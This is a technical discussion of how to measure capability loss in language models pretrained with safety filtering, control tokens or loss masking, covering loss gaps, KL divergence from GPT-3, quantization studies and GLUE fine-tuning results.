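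The 4.5-nat gap is for the whole text, so the gap per token depends on length. It would be 0.9 nats for a five-token insult and 0.011 nats for a 400-token article with the same chance of acceptance. The overcount is worst on collections of short comments. The ideal model's gap is about 0.018 nats per token on a mixed test in which a tenth of the sentences resemble the 20-token example and readers would almost certainly accept the rest. If the designers want the model never to produce a certain text, $P(\text{good}\mid x)$ is zero and the ideal model's loss on that text is infinite.

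The formula also locates the extra loss within a text. At token $n$, the ideal model's loss exceeds the baseline's by

$$\ln P(\text{good}\mid x_{<n}) - \ln P(\text{good}\mid x_{\le n})$$

The ideal model's extra loss over the baseline is large only where a word makes the text much less acceptable. In an abusive post, most of it falls on the first clear insult. The ideal model then predicts the remaining words about as well as the baseline does, because the post is already unacceptable. A model that has never learned how such posts continue would have a higher loss throughout. Plotting the extra loss token by token could therefore separate avoidance from ignorance, which an average over the whole document mixes together.

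A rough calculation suggests that most of the gap in the 2021 filtering experiments came from the model's ignorance of toxic text. The strictest filter raised the loss on the most toxic pages by 0.90 nats per token. Under the scores Welbl and colleagues used, a page rated 0.9 has about a 0.1 chance of being acceptable. The ideal gap for such a page with 400 tokens is therefore less than 0.006 nats per token. Even making the page a million times less likely would add only 13.8 nats to its loss, or 0.035 per token. So most of the measured gap was intended only if the designers also wanted the model to know little about toxic writing.

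### Why a rise on kept text is better evidence

On kept text, the ideal model has a slightly lower loss than the baseline because it moves probability from unwanted text to everything else. If readers would accept a 20-token sentence with probability 0.999, the ideal model's loss is about 0.00005 nats per token lower. The same holds on average for any kind of wanted text, since no model can have a lower average loss on a type of text than one that reproduces its distribution exactly.

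Avoiding unwanted text therefore cannot explain a higher loss on kept text. In the 2021 experiments, the filter that kept 57% of documents should ideally have lowered the loss on those documents by 0.56 nats each, or about 0.001 nats per token for a 400-token page. Instead, the loss rose by 0.02. With the strictest filter, the loss on the least toxic pages rose by 0.17. Such rises are evidence of real collateral loss, or of training on less text or repeated text.

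The damage may not be visible in what the model writes. In a study by Welbl and colleagues, human raters judged 97% of the strictly filtered model's passages comprehensible and 90% consistent with the prompt, compared with 98% and 92% for the baseline. But these ratings check fluency, and a model that knows less can still write fluently.

### Large changes with a small loss gap

Welbl and colleagues also prove that test-time filtering can drastically change output while barely changing loss. In this kind of filtering, an ordinary model generates a text and a classifier checks it. If the classifier flags the text, the program accepts it with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the minimum acceptance rate, and otherwise discards it and tries again. The minimum acceptance rate keeps the program from looping forever.

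Let $c(x)$ be the probability of accepting text $x$, which is 1 for unflagged text and $\varepsilon$ for flagged text. The filtered system produces $x$ with probability

$$p_c(x) = \frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z}$$

where $p(x)$ is now the ordinary model's probability and $Z$ is the average acceptance probability over its output. Since $c(x)$ is at least $\varepsilon$ and $Z$ is at most 1, $p_c(x)$ is at least $\varepsilon\,p(x)$. Taking negative logarithms and dividing by the text's length in tokens, $n$, gives

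$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln p_c(x) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{n}\ln p(x) - \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

The filter can add at most $-(\ln\varepsilon)/n$ to the loss per token. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, that is 0.046 nats.

The bound holds for any classifier, however bad. The paper gives the example of a classifier that flags every text mentioning female actors. If such texts were 5% of the model's output before filtering, they would be about 0.05% afterwards, or one in 1,900. Yet the loss on a 100-token biography of an actress would rise by no more than 0.046 nats. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, the model would almost never produce such texts, and the loss would still rise by at most 0.18 nats.

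This is the ideal model's formula again, with $c(x)$ in place of $P(\text{good}\mid x)$ and $Z$ in place of $P(\text{good})$. Suppressing a text adds a fixed number of nats to its loss, however long the text is. Averaged over the text's tokens, this increase looks like serious damage on a short insult but almost disappears on a long biography.

The researchers found small gaps in practice too. They generated four passages at a time, kept the one a classifier rated least toxic, and calculated upper limits for the loss gap on Wikipedia sentences about six groups of people. The limits for all six groups were between 0.09 and 0.13 nats. Given the bound, these small and similar limits are weak evidence that the system still writes about every group as readily as before.

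The paper extends the point to training by considering a model that matches its data perfectly. Filtering that model's output and training a new model on the result amounts to training on filtered data. If the new model learned perfectly, it would have the same small loss gaps and the same missing topics. Real training is less exact, and filtered pretraining produced much larger gaps in the same study. The bound therefore shows only that a small gap does not prove that nothing important has changed, and it does not limit what a filtered model can lose.

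In the ideal case, the model retains its knowledge of female actors and predicts a biography well once it is under way, but has almost lost its tendency to start one. But missing knowledge can have little effect on loss. If a model's probability for the one word that states a fact falls from 0.5 to 0.01, its average loss over a 100-token passage rises by only 0.039 nats.

### Scoring a model trained with control tokens

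Unlike an ordinary model, a model trained with control tokens has a different loss on the same text depending on which tag precedes it. The table shows the loss gap for an ideal model, in nats per token, on two 20-token sentences. Readers would accept the first with probability 0.01 and the second with probability 0.999.

| Scoring method | Unwanted sentence | Ordinary sentence |
|---|---|---|
| With the "good" tag | +0.225 | −0.005 |
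| Averaged over both tags | 0 | 0 |
| With the tag that matches the sentence | −0.115 | −0.005 |

Scoring with the "good" tag measures the model as people will use it, and has the overcount that the ideal formula describes. Averaging over tags measures what the model has learned across modes. Scoring with the matching tag gives the altered model an unfair advantage, because the tag provides information about the sentence that the baseline does not get.

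To average over tags, researchers have to combine probabilities and then take the logarithm:

$$p(x) = P(\text{good})\,p(x\mid\text{good}) + P(\text{bad})\,p(x\mid\text{bad})$$

Averaging the two losses instead would give the unwanted sentence a false gap of 0.19 nats per token. When every sentence has its own tag, as in the 2023 experiments, a ten-sentence document has 1,024 possible sequences of tags. A shortcut is to give the earlier sentences the classifier's tags and average only over the two possible tags for the next sentence.

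The tags themselves should not count as test tokens, because they are easy to predict. Suppose a model's loss is 3 nats on ordinary words and 0.2 on tags. Counting one tag with every 20 words would lower the average by 0.13 nats without any improvement in the model.

Korbak and colleagues used the "good" tag when they compared their models with GPT-3, and for Python they inserted it before every line. This is a demanding test, because a model that reproduced the toxicity threshold perfectly would assign no probability to the 95% of sentences tagged "bad", even the harmless ones. Real models cannot reproduce the threshold that exactly, but part of any apparent loss of capability may still come from where the researchers set it.

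Leaving out the tag causes a different problem, because the model may have seen little untagged text. Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the model's capability by their measure. They suspect that untagged text was otherwise too unfamiliar to the model.

### Evidence from metadata conditioning

Metadata conditioning is the same technique with a different kind of tag, such as a page's web address. Researchers usually use it to make training more efficient, but the experiments are larger than the 2023 study's, and several report both loss and benchmark scores.

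In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained 1.6-billion-parameter models on 160 billion tokens. They put the site's address before each document for the first 90% of training and used the documents alone for the last 10%. They left the address out of the loss because early experiments suggested that training on it slightly hurt later performance. The table compares the result with ordinary training and two alternatives that take more compute.

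| Training | Validation perplexity | Average score on ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.2 | 55.7 |
| Ordinary, on selected data | 13.3 | 56.0 |
| Ordinary, with 50% more tokens | 12.9 | 56.7 |
| With addresses, then plain text | 13.3 | 56.7 |

The tagged model has marginally worse perplexity than the ordinary model, but its average score is a point better. Its loss is 0.03 nats higher than that of the model with more data, yet their average scores are equal. A loss gap of 0.03 nats is therefore compatible with no drop in average score on these tasks. This does not prove that perplexity and average score are unrelated, because there was only one run of each kind and the perplexities cover a narrow range.

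A model trained only with addresses and tested without them averaged 50.3, more than five points below the ordinary model. Using plain text for the final tenth of training turned this deficit into a gain, so most of the deficit probably came from the unfamiliar format. A researcher who scored a tagged model without its tag could easily mistake such a deficit for lost ability.

The choice of tag also changes a finished model's score. Gao and colleagues gave one model common-sense questions with no worked examples. It scored 54.7 without a web address, 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9 with the address of a trivia site.

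Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared types of tags in 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, a tenth of them untagged. They tested each model with and without a suitable tag, gave it five worked examples per question, and averaged the scores over nine tasks.

| Tag in training | Tested without a tag | Tested with a tag |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 46.7 | not tested |
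| Web address | 47.8 | 48.3 |
| Topic and format | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| Quality score | 46.6 | 47.0 |

The quality score is the closest of these to a "good" or "bad" tag. The model trained with it looks 0.1 points worse than the baseline when tested without the tag and 0.3 points better when tested with it. Without worked examples or a tag, it was 0.9 points worse. Chance could explain some of these small differences, but changing only the test method was enough to move the model from below the baseline to above it. The baseline got no tag, which could bias the comparison, although adding invented addresses raised the ordinary model's score in the earlier study by only 0.1 points.

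Fan and colleagues did not reproduce the benefit of the two-stage recipe. Their version scored 46.7, the same as the baseline. They mention differences in data, models and test software as possible reasons.

Tags can also lower loss in ways that have little to do with ability. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found no clear relation between training loss and test scores among the tagged models that beat ordinary training. The exception was models trained with full web addresses, whose loss fell visibly faster. They attribute this to copying, since an address often contains words from the page's title. A control token such as "good" contains much less information about the text, but with any tag that describes the text, lower loss may not reflect greater ability.

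The clearest case of loss missing a serious failure comes from artificial data. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated symbol sequences from 32 related grammars. They trained some models with tags at the start of half the sequences, which gave some or all of the rules used to generate each one. When tested without tags, these models had practically the same average loss as a model trained without any. The failure appeared when the researchers gave each model the first few symbols of a sequence and counted how often it completed the sequence grammatically.

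| Tags in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10-symbol prompt | 25-symbol prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three of five rules | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five rules | 0% | 74% | 83% |

The tagged models had learned to rely on the tags and could not work out the grammar from five symbols, but they caught up when given longer prompts. Sequences ran from 32 to 243 symbols, so a failure near the beginning probably had little effect on the average loss. Natural language is far less rigid than these grammars, so a similar collapse in a real model seems unlikely. Still, reporting loss separately for the first few tokens of a document would be an easy way to look for a milder version.

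### Loss masking

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford treat loss as a privileged measure because of loss masking, the version of token filtering in which the model can still read the filtered tokens. Training never directly raises the probability of the masked tokens, so a high loss on them is almost guaranteed, whatever else the model learns.

If a filter masks only the drug's name in "She took ibuprofen and the fever came down", the model gets no practice at predicting "ibuprofen", but it still practices predicting "came down" after reading "ibuprofen" and can learn from this that the drug lowers fevers. Its loss on the drug's name would then exaggerate how much medical knowledge the filter had removed. Replacing the name with a blank marker prevents the model from learning this way, but makes the remaining text less coherent. Masking whole documents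 avoids the problem because the model then trains on none of the document's tokens.

Loss masking also makes the capability drop look larger than it is when loss is measured on unfiltered text. If 5% of the test tokens are of a kind that was masked in training, and the model's loss on them is 3 nats higher than the baseline's, the overall gap is 0.15 nats even when the model predicts every other token as well as the baseline. A reported training loss that skips the masked tokens isn't directly comparable with the baseline's, because the two are computed on different text.

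Some methods intentionally let knowledge leak through context. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) introduces a selective loss that lets a model learn from risky text without learning to write it. High loss on the risky tokens is therefore intended, and a better test of understanding is the model's loss on the harmless tokens that follow them, compared with a baseline's loss on the same tokens. The paper leaves pretraining from scratch with this method to future work.

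Masking can apply to the control token that marks quarantined text as well as to the text itself. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares two models, taken from a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, that differ only in whether they were trained to predict this token. The model that wasn't trained to predict it was markedly safer and kept slightly more capability, though the reason is unclear. The result fits the earlier finding that training on web addresses slightly hurt performance.

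One way around the privileged measure is to test behaviour directly. *Surprise Masking* (2026) compares three ways of handling private data in fine-tuning: masking the loss on selected tokens, blocking the model's access to those tokens, and dropping whole records. It judges each by how much private data an attacker can extract and how well the model still writes code. Neither test depends on the loss that masking alters.

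## KL divergence from a reference model

Held-out loss depends on who wrote the test text. For their main measure of capability, Korbak and colleagues used text written by a stronger model, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which they call "a gold-standard of LM capabilities" in their LessWrong summary. They measured how far each of their small models was from GPT-3 using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Ranking models by this divergence gives the same order as ranking them by their loss on text that GPT-3 wrote.

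### Definition and direction

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the reference model gives to a text $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the tested model gives to it. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two, over texts drawn from the reference model:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero if the reference model and the tested model give every text the same probability, and positive otherwise. A single text contributes a negative amount if the tested model gives it a higher probability than the reference model does, but the sum over all texts is never negative.

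The order of the two models matters because KL divergence weights each text by its probability under the first model. Suppose only three texts are possible: a news report, a recipe, and one repeated word. A narrow model has almost stopped writing recipes, and a rambling model writes the repeated word a third of the time.

| | Reference model | Narrow model | Rambling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
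| Recipe | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Repeated word | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| KL, texts drawn from the reference model | 0 | 1.13 | 0.37 |
| KL, texts drawn from the tested model | 0 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

With texts drawn from the reference model, the narrow model has a much higher divergence than the rambling model. The recipe alone adds 0.39 × ln 39 = 1.43 nats, and the narrow model's higher probability for the news report brings the total down to 1.13. The repeated word raises the rambling model's divergence only by taking probability away from the other two texts. With texts drawn from the tested model, the rambling model has the higher divergence, because the repeated word now counts for a third of its average.

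The first direction penalizes rubbish only lightly. If a share $g$ of a model's texts are ones the reference model never writes, and the rest follow the reference model's distribution exactly, its KL is $-\ln(1-g)$. A model that produced rubbish half the time would have a KL of 0.69 nats per text, or 0.011 nats per token for texts of 64 tokens.

Machine-learning researchers call the first direction "forward" or mode-covering, and the second "reverse" or mode-seeking. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning, which minimises the forward direction, causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, which minimises the reverse. The names suggest the opposite, that a model trained on the forward direction should keep all its abilities and one trained on the reverse should lose some. In the paper's simulations with bell curves, the pattern the names suggest could appear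 when the starting distribution had a single peak, but not when it had several. The toy example therefore shows which errors each direction counts, but is a poor guide to how training on either one changes a model.

### The estimate from GPT-3 samples

The KL divergence can't be summed over all possible texts, so Korbak and colleagues estimated it from samples. They drew 4,096 texts of up to 64 tokens from GPT-3 through its public API, ending a text early if GPT-3 produced its end-of-document marker. They sampled at temperature 1 and did not exclude unlikely tokens. This matters because the KL divergence weights each text by the probability GPT-3 assigns to it, and a lower temperature would have favoured the most predictable texts.

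They then took the log-probability of each sample under GPT-3 and under the model being tested, and averaged the difference:

$$\hat D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln\frac{p(x_n)}{\pi_\theta(x_n)}, \qquad N = 4096$$

The KL divergence is measured in nats per sample, so a model that is 0.1 nats per token worse than another can have a KL up to 6.4 nats higher. The test contains at most 262,144 tokens, which is small for a held-out set.

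Korbak and colleagues reused the same samples for every model to reduce the noise, and the reduction can be large. If the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 30 nats across samples, drawing new samples for each model would give the difference between two models a standard error of about 0.66 nats. With shared samples, a text that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and only the variation in the difference between their log-ratios matters. If that difference has a standard deviation of 5 nats, the standard error is 0.08 nats.

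For the Python task they replaced GPT-3 with a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. The KL values for prose and code come from different reference models and different texts, so their sizes are not comparable.

Researchers who can see a reference model's full next-token probabilities can reduce noise by computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary at every position, instead of using only the sampled token. This works because the KL over whole texts equals the sum of the KLs at each token, as *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out in a proof. Rounding errors become a problem when the models are nearly identical. For one lightly compressed model, *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that a standard software function understated the average KL by 19% and returned impossible negative values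 for 30% of tokens. Such errors would hardly affect a comparison of small models with GPT-3, because those models differ much more.

### Equivalence to loss on the reference model's text

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the estimate splits into two averages:

$$\hat D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \ln p(x_n) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \ln \pi_\theta(x_n)$$

The first average involves only GPT-3. Since the samples are the same for every model, it is the same number for every model too. The second, with its minus sign, is the tested model's loss, added up over each sample. Let $G$ be the collection of GPT-3 samples and $m$ their average length in tokens. For an altered model and its baseline, the first average cancels:

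$$\hat D_{\text{altered}} - \hat D_{\text{baseline}} = m\,\Delta(G)$$

The difference in KL between two models is the difference in their loss on GPT-3's text, multiplied by a constant. Korbak and colleagues could therefore have ranked their models in the same order using only text sampled from GPT-3, without its probabilities.

A percentage increase in KL depends on the reference model's loss on its own samples, which is unrelated to the altered model's abilities. Suppose GPT-3, the reference model, has a loss of 2.5 nats per token on its own samples, while the baseline has a loss of 3.5 and the altered model 3.6. Subtracting GPT-3's loss from each gives a KL per token of 1.0 for the baseline and 1.1 for the altered model, a 10% increase, while the loss rises by about 3%.

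### What GPT-3's text brings into the test

A test made of GPT-3's samples includes any insults GPT-3 writes, but these may add little to the KL. If 1% of the samples are insulting, and an altered model produces such texts a hundred times less often but otherwise matches GPT-3 exactly, its KL is only 0.036 nats per sample.

Personal information is probably a bigger problem. The detector for that task counts the names of people, places and organisations, and ordinary news writing contains many of them. If an altered model gives each name a tenth of the probability that the baseline gives it, each name adds 2.3 nats, and three names in a sample add 6.9. That is as much as a loss gap of 0.11 nats on every token of a 64-token text, even though the model may have changed only as its designers intended.

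The same applies to style. Codex was trained on public code, much of which breaks Python's style guide, so its samples probably break it too. A model trained to follow the guide gives a lower probability to lines that break it.

The samples are also only 64 tokens long, about 50 words, so the test covers the openings of documents and cannot show whether a model uses information from several pages back.

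The standard also includes GPT-3's mistakes. Suppose GPT-3 completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40%. A model that gives Canberra 95% and Sydney 5% is more accurate, but it has a KL of 0.56 nats on that word, compared with zero for a model that matches GPT-3's probabilities. This hardly matters for models with 124 million parameters, which have learned less than GPT-3 about almost everything, but a current model would need a much stronger reference.

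Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours models trained like GPT-3, by ordinary pretraining with no alignment constraints, and that such constraints may change a model's distribution without affecting its performance on tasks. They repeated the measurement with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, as the reference model and got very similar results. This is some evidence that the ranking does not depend on features specific to GPT-3, though it would be stronger if the second reference model had not been derived from GPT-3.

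They also report that KL from GPT-3 detected the worst failures they saw, such as repetition and loss of variety. The toy example suggests that it should detect lost variety well and repetition less well. The tested model is also given only GPT-3's text here, so this measure would miss a loop that begins after one of the model's own odd sentences.

Korbak and colleagues separately checked 2,048 samples from each model, measuring how varied the words were across all the samples and how many different words an average sample contained. Conditional training, and to some degree filtering, reduced variety across samples but led to about as little repetition within each sample as the baseline. Unlikelihood training and the two reward-weighted methods preserved variety across samples but led to slightly more repetition within each one. None of the methods caused a serious collapse.

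### Results on the three tasks

On toxicity, conditional training had the lowest KL and the lowest toxicity score of the five altered objectives. On personal information and Python style, no other objective beat it on both KL and the task's score. Each of the other four was beaten on both measures by another objective on at least one task.

Filtering reduced unwanted text well, and on Python style it did better than conditional training. But it had the largest capability penalty of any method on both personal information and code. Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression clearly raised KL but only slightly reduced unwanted text. Unlikelihood training had a large effect on toxicity but little on the other two tasks.

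Being unbeaten on both measures at once is a weak requirement. Filtering had the best style score on Python, so no other method could beat it on both, however high filtering's KL was. The toxicity result is much stronger because conditional training came first on each measure separately. Korbak and colleagues plot the KL values, which is enough to rank the methods but gives little indication of how much ability a model loses under each one.

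The filtering results need particular care to interpret. Part of the KL penalty for filtering personal information may be intended change, because many of the names in GPT-3's samples are of the kind that the filter selected against. On code, filtering had the largest KL penalty but was the only method to match the baseline on one measure of solving programming problems. Both filtered models also trained on repeated documents.

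The personal-information task is the fairest comparison for the two reward-weighted methods. All six objectives used a batch size of 64 on that task, so they made the same number of parameter updates, unlike on the toxicity task.

### Settings chosen with the same measure

Korbak and colleagues chose $t$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ partly based on KL from GPT-3, measured on the same 4,096 samples, so the reported KL is not an independent test of those settings.

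Sampling noise is probably a minor part of the problem. If five settings were equally good and the standard error were 0.08 nats, the luckiest would look about 0.09 nats better than the average. New samples would remove that bias, but a more serious one would remain, because the chosen settings suit this particular measure and may not be the best for other abilities. Only a different kind of test, such as task scores, can check for that.

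The format of the test can affect the measured KL divergence. For the KL test on prose, the researchers put one "good" tag at the start of each GPT-3 sample and none before the later sentences. A model that assigns 99% probability to a tag before each sentence should give the actual first word of an untagged sentence about a hundredth of its normal probability. This adds 4.6 nats per sentence unless the scoring program excludes the tags. The researchers did exclude them when they generated text from the models.

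The scoring probably avoided most of this penalty. Otherwise, leaving 1% of training sentences untagged should have lowered the KL a great deal, but it lowered it only slightly. Any remaining penalty would have counted against conditional training, which had the best results anyway.

### KL from a model's own starting point

Many papers report a fine-tuned or compressed model's KL divergence from the original model. The formula is the same, but by the identity above, this KL equals the changed model's loss on text generated by the original, minus the original's own loss on that text. No model can predict that text better on average than the original does, so any change in the output distribution makes the KL positive, even if the change is an improvement. For example, if the original splits its probability between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the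 right answer will have a higher KL than one that hasn't changed.

KL divergence from the starting model measures how much a model has changed, so it can never show a negative capability cost, meaning an improvement. KL divergence from a stronger reference model, such as GPT-3, can show one because the altered model may be closer to the reference than the baseline is.

Alignment-shaped pretraining begins with random parameters, so the baseline is the closest equivalent to a starting model. KL from the baseline would be positive even if the alteration had no effect. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared public models by the log-probabilities they gave to 10,000 passages from the Pile. Models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their random seed were about 0.1 bits per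 byte apart. Fine-tuning moved models by a median of 0.40 bits per byte, four times as much. A KL of 0.1 bits per byte from the baseline would therefore not be evidence that filtering had any effect.

These values are useful only for comparisons within that study. Kishino and colleagues estimate KL from how the log-probabilities of whole passages vary, and find a median of 0.49 bits per byte for models compressed to 4 bits per parameter. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 1.4 nats per token. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, computed KL token by token for other models and compression methods, and found a median of about 0.11 nats.

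*RL's Razor* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and found that KL from the base model, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much of its other abilities a model lost. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small network to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, then trained it further on the digits alone. How much it forgot about the clothes followed a single curve when plotted against KL, whichever training method they used.

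There is also a mathematical limit on the damage. *RL Forgets!* derives it for a model that changes after learning a task. If the reward for each answer lies between 0 and 1, the average lost reward is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,H\,\bar D}$$

where $H$ is the length of an answer in tokens and $\bar D$ the average KL per token from the old model, on text that the old model wrote. For answers of 200 tokens and a KL of 0.001 nats per token, the model could lose up to 32 percentage points, so even a tiny KL guarantees little. Once the KL for a whole answer reaches 2 nats, the limit is 100 points and rules out nothing. A small model compared with GPT-3 passes that point on a 64-token text if its loss is just 0.03 nats per token above GPT-3's. Whether KL predicts task scores in practice is therefore a question for experiments.

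### Evidence from compressed models

Most of these experiments involve quantization, which compresses a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits. Quantization suits the question well because one original model can have dozens of compressed versions, and measuring KL takes much less compute than running a full set of benchmarks.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures of capability, such as accuracy and perplexity, from measures of distance, such as KL. It also counts "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Compressing a model mostly changed its accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points, but flipped as many as 13.6% of its answers. KL closely tracked the number of flips, with a rank correlation of 0.981 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

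The two kinds of flip largely cancelled out. The models were less confident in their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changed those more often, and some of the changed answers were correct. Dutta and colleagues still regard flips as damage, because compressed models with many flips did worse in open-ended conversation.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, wrote the point as an equation. Suppose a test has $N$ questions, the compressed model and the original differ in correctness on $v$ of them, and a fraction $f$ of those differences are improvements. Then

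$$\text{score}_{\text{compressed}} = \text{score}_{\text{original}} + \frac{v\,(2f-1)}{N}$$

If a model and its reference differ in correctness on 100 of 1,000 questions, the model's score matches the reference's when 50 of those differences are improvements and is 2 percentage points lower when 40 are. KL divergence tracks the number of differences well but is a much weaker guide to the share that are improvements.

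They tested this on 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. Across all versions, higher KL went with a lower average benchmark score, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither differed significantly from zero. Changing how they computed KL, or replacing it with perplexity, made no real difference.

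The correlation collapses partly because they set the KL limit for "closest" so that the correlation below it would not be significant. In a second analysis, they kept only versions with at least 99% of the original's score, and the correlations were again near zero (−0.07 and −0.23). But when models are chosen for having almost equal scores, the remaining differences are mainly due to chance, which leaves little for any measure to predict.

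Their test on individual programming problems avoids this difficulty. They took problems that exactly one of two compressed models solved, and predicted that the model with the lower KL on each problem was the one that solved it. The prediction was right 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) report more favourable results in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*. Across seven models, accuracy fell roughly linearly as KL from the original model rose, even when the compressed model was close to the original. They use this relationship to decide how far to compress a model after a single benchmark measurement.

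The two findings may be compatible. Helcig and colleagues also report that an uncompressed model's scores vary by about 1% from run to run, because its answers are sampled at random. If a difference of 0.05 nats lowers accuracy by 1%, the linear relationship is real, but the run-to-run variation is too large to use it to rank models 0.01 nats apart.

Models with the same KL can also differ greatly in accuracy if researchers change them in different ways. Felicio compared two methods of pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters. Both gave a 4-billion-parameter model a KL of 0.10 nats from the original on school mathematics problems, and both changed nearly the same share of its word choices. But one pruned model lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

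Felicio's larger comparison used 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 models to test how well KL predicts the share of positions where a copy's most likely next token changed. KL ranked two copies in the wrong order in 0.2% of pairs on the same model and text, but in 10.8% of pairs across different models and texts. The error rate is higher across models and texts mainly because KL is an average, and in some kinds of text a few tokens account for most of it. In worked mathematics, all but a handful of tokens are certain, so the same KL means fewer changed tokens than in ordinary prose.

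The number of changed tokens also grows roughly with the square root of KL, so a method that halves the KL changes only about 29% fewer tokens.

These studies bear only indirectly on the 2023 experiments, because a compressed model is supposed to copy the original, while an altered model is supposed to differ from GPT-3 in some respects. But the small models were all far from GPT-3, and KL predicted scores best among the compressed models furthest from their originals, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.94. A large KL penalty, like the one for reward-weighted regression, is therefore reasonable evidence of lost ability. A small difference between conditional training and the baseline could come from GPT-3's style, the placement of the tags or a real change in ability, and KL alone cannot distinguish these causes.

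## Scores after fine-tuning

Loss and KL divergence can rise when a model stops writing unwanted text, even if it has lost no ability. Fine-tuning scores mostly avoid this problem because a labelled task, such as telling favourable film reviews from hostile ones, requires the model to read text but not to write any. A model that almost never writes insults can still do well at telling insulting sentences from polite ones if its internal representations (the numbers it computes as it reads) of the two differ enough.

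*Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions, and finds that post-training changes how the models read out what they represent. A model can hold information that it doesn't use by default, and fine-tuning is one way to get the model to use it. A fine-tuning score therefore estimates what a model's representations can support, and is a poor guide to how the model behaves before fine-tuning.

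### The GLUE protocol

Korbak and colleagues used eight of the nine GLUE tasks. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in SST-2, whether a film review is positive. In MRPC, QQP and STS-B, it judges whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. In MNLI, QNLI and RTE, it judges whether one text follows from another or answers it. The researchers left out their Python models because GLUE consists of English prose.

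For each task, they added a classification head, a new output layer that turns the model's representation of the text into a choice of label. They trained the model for up to six passes through the task's training data, stopping early if its score on a development set stopped improving. They fine-tuned each model on each task three times with different random seeds and averaged the test scores. With twelve models and eight tasks, that made 288 runs.

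They chose the fine-tuning settings by trying four learning rates and three batch sizes on each task, but only with the toxicity baseline. They then used the baseline's best settings for every other model. This saved a great deal of computing, but it could favour the baseline, because the best learning rate depends on the parameters a model starts from. Suppose two models could both reach 80% on a task, one with a learning rate of 0.0001 and the other with 0.00002. If researchers tune only the first model and the second scores 78% at the first model's learning rate, the two-point gap comes entirely from the tuning.

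The personal-information baseline also used borrowed settings. These settings probably suited it well, because it had the same objective, learning rate and batch size as the toxicity baseline and trained on similar text.

### Results on toxicity and personal information

The table gives each model's average GLUE score and the reported spread across restarts. The middle column shows how much of the toxicity baseline's advantage over an untrained network each altered model lost.

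| Objective | Toxicity | Share of advantage lost | Personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining (baseline) | 72.1 ± 0.74 | 0% | 72.1 ± 0.66 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 ± 0.60 | 4% | 72.5 ± 0.91 |
| Filtering | 71.0 ± 0.47 | 6% | 71.4 ± 0.55 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 ± 0.39 | 18% | 72.9 ± 0.61 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 ± 0.83 | 33% | 72.7 ± 0.41 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 ± 1.57 | 74% | 70.1 ± 2.29 |

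The scale needs a floor because a network can learn a good deal from the GLUE training sets alone. A randomly initialised model with the same architecture, fine-tuned without any pretraining, averaged 53.4. The baseline's advantage is therefore 18.7 points, and a model with score $s$ has lost the fraction

$$\frac{72.1 - s}{72.1 - 53.4}$$

Filtering lowered the score by 1.1 points, which is 1.5% of the baseline's score but 6% of the gain from pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which has the same architecture, averaged 76.0 and serves as a ceiling.

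The poor result for reward-weighted regression on toxicity probably overstates the harm the objective does. On MNLI the model scored 56.4, slightly below the untrained network's 57.8, but the researchers had tuned the untrained network's settings separately, an advantage the reward-weighted model lacked. The larger batch size on the toxicity task may also have held back both weighted objectives. They came much closer to the baseline on personal information, where every objective used the same batch size.

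### Which differences exceed the noise

On toxicity, the deficits for unlikelihood training and the two weighted objectives are several times the reported spread. The deficits for conditional training and filtering are about as large as the spread, as are all the differences on personal information.

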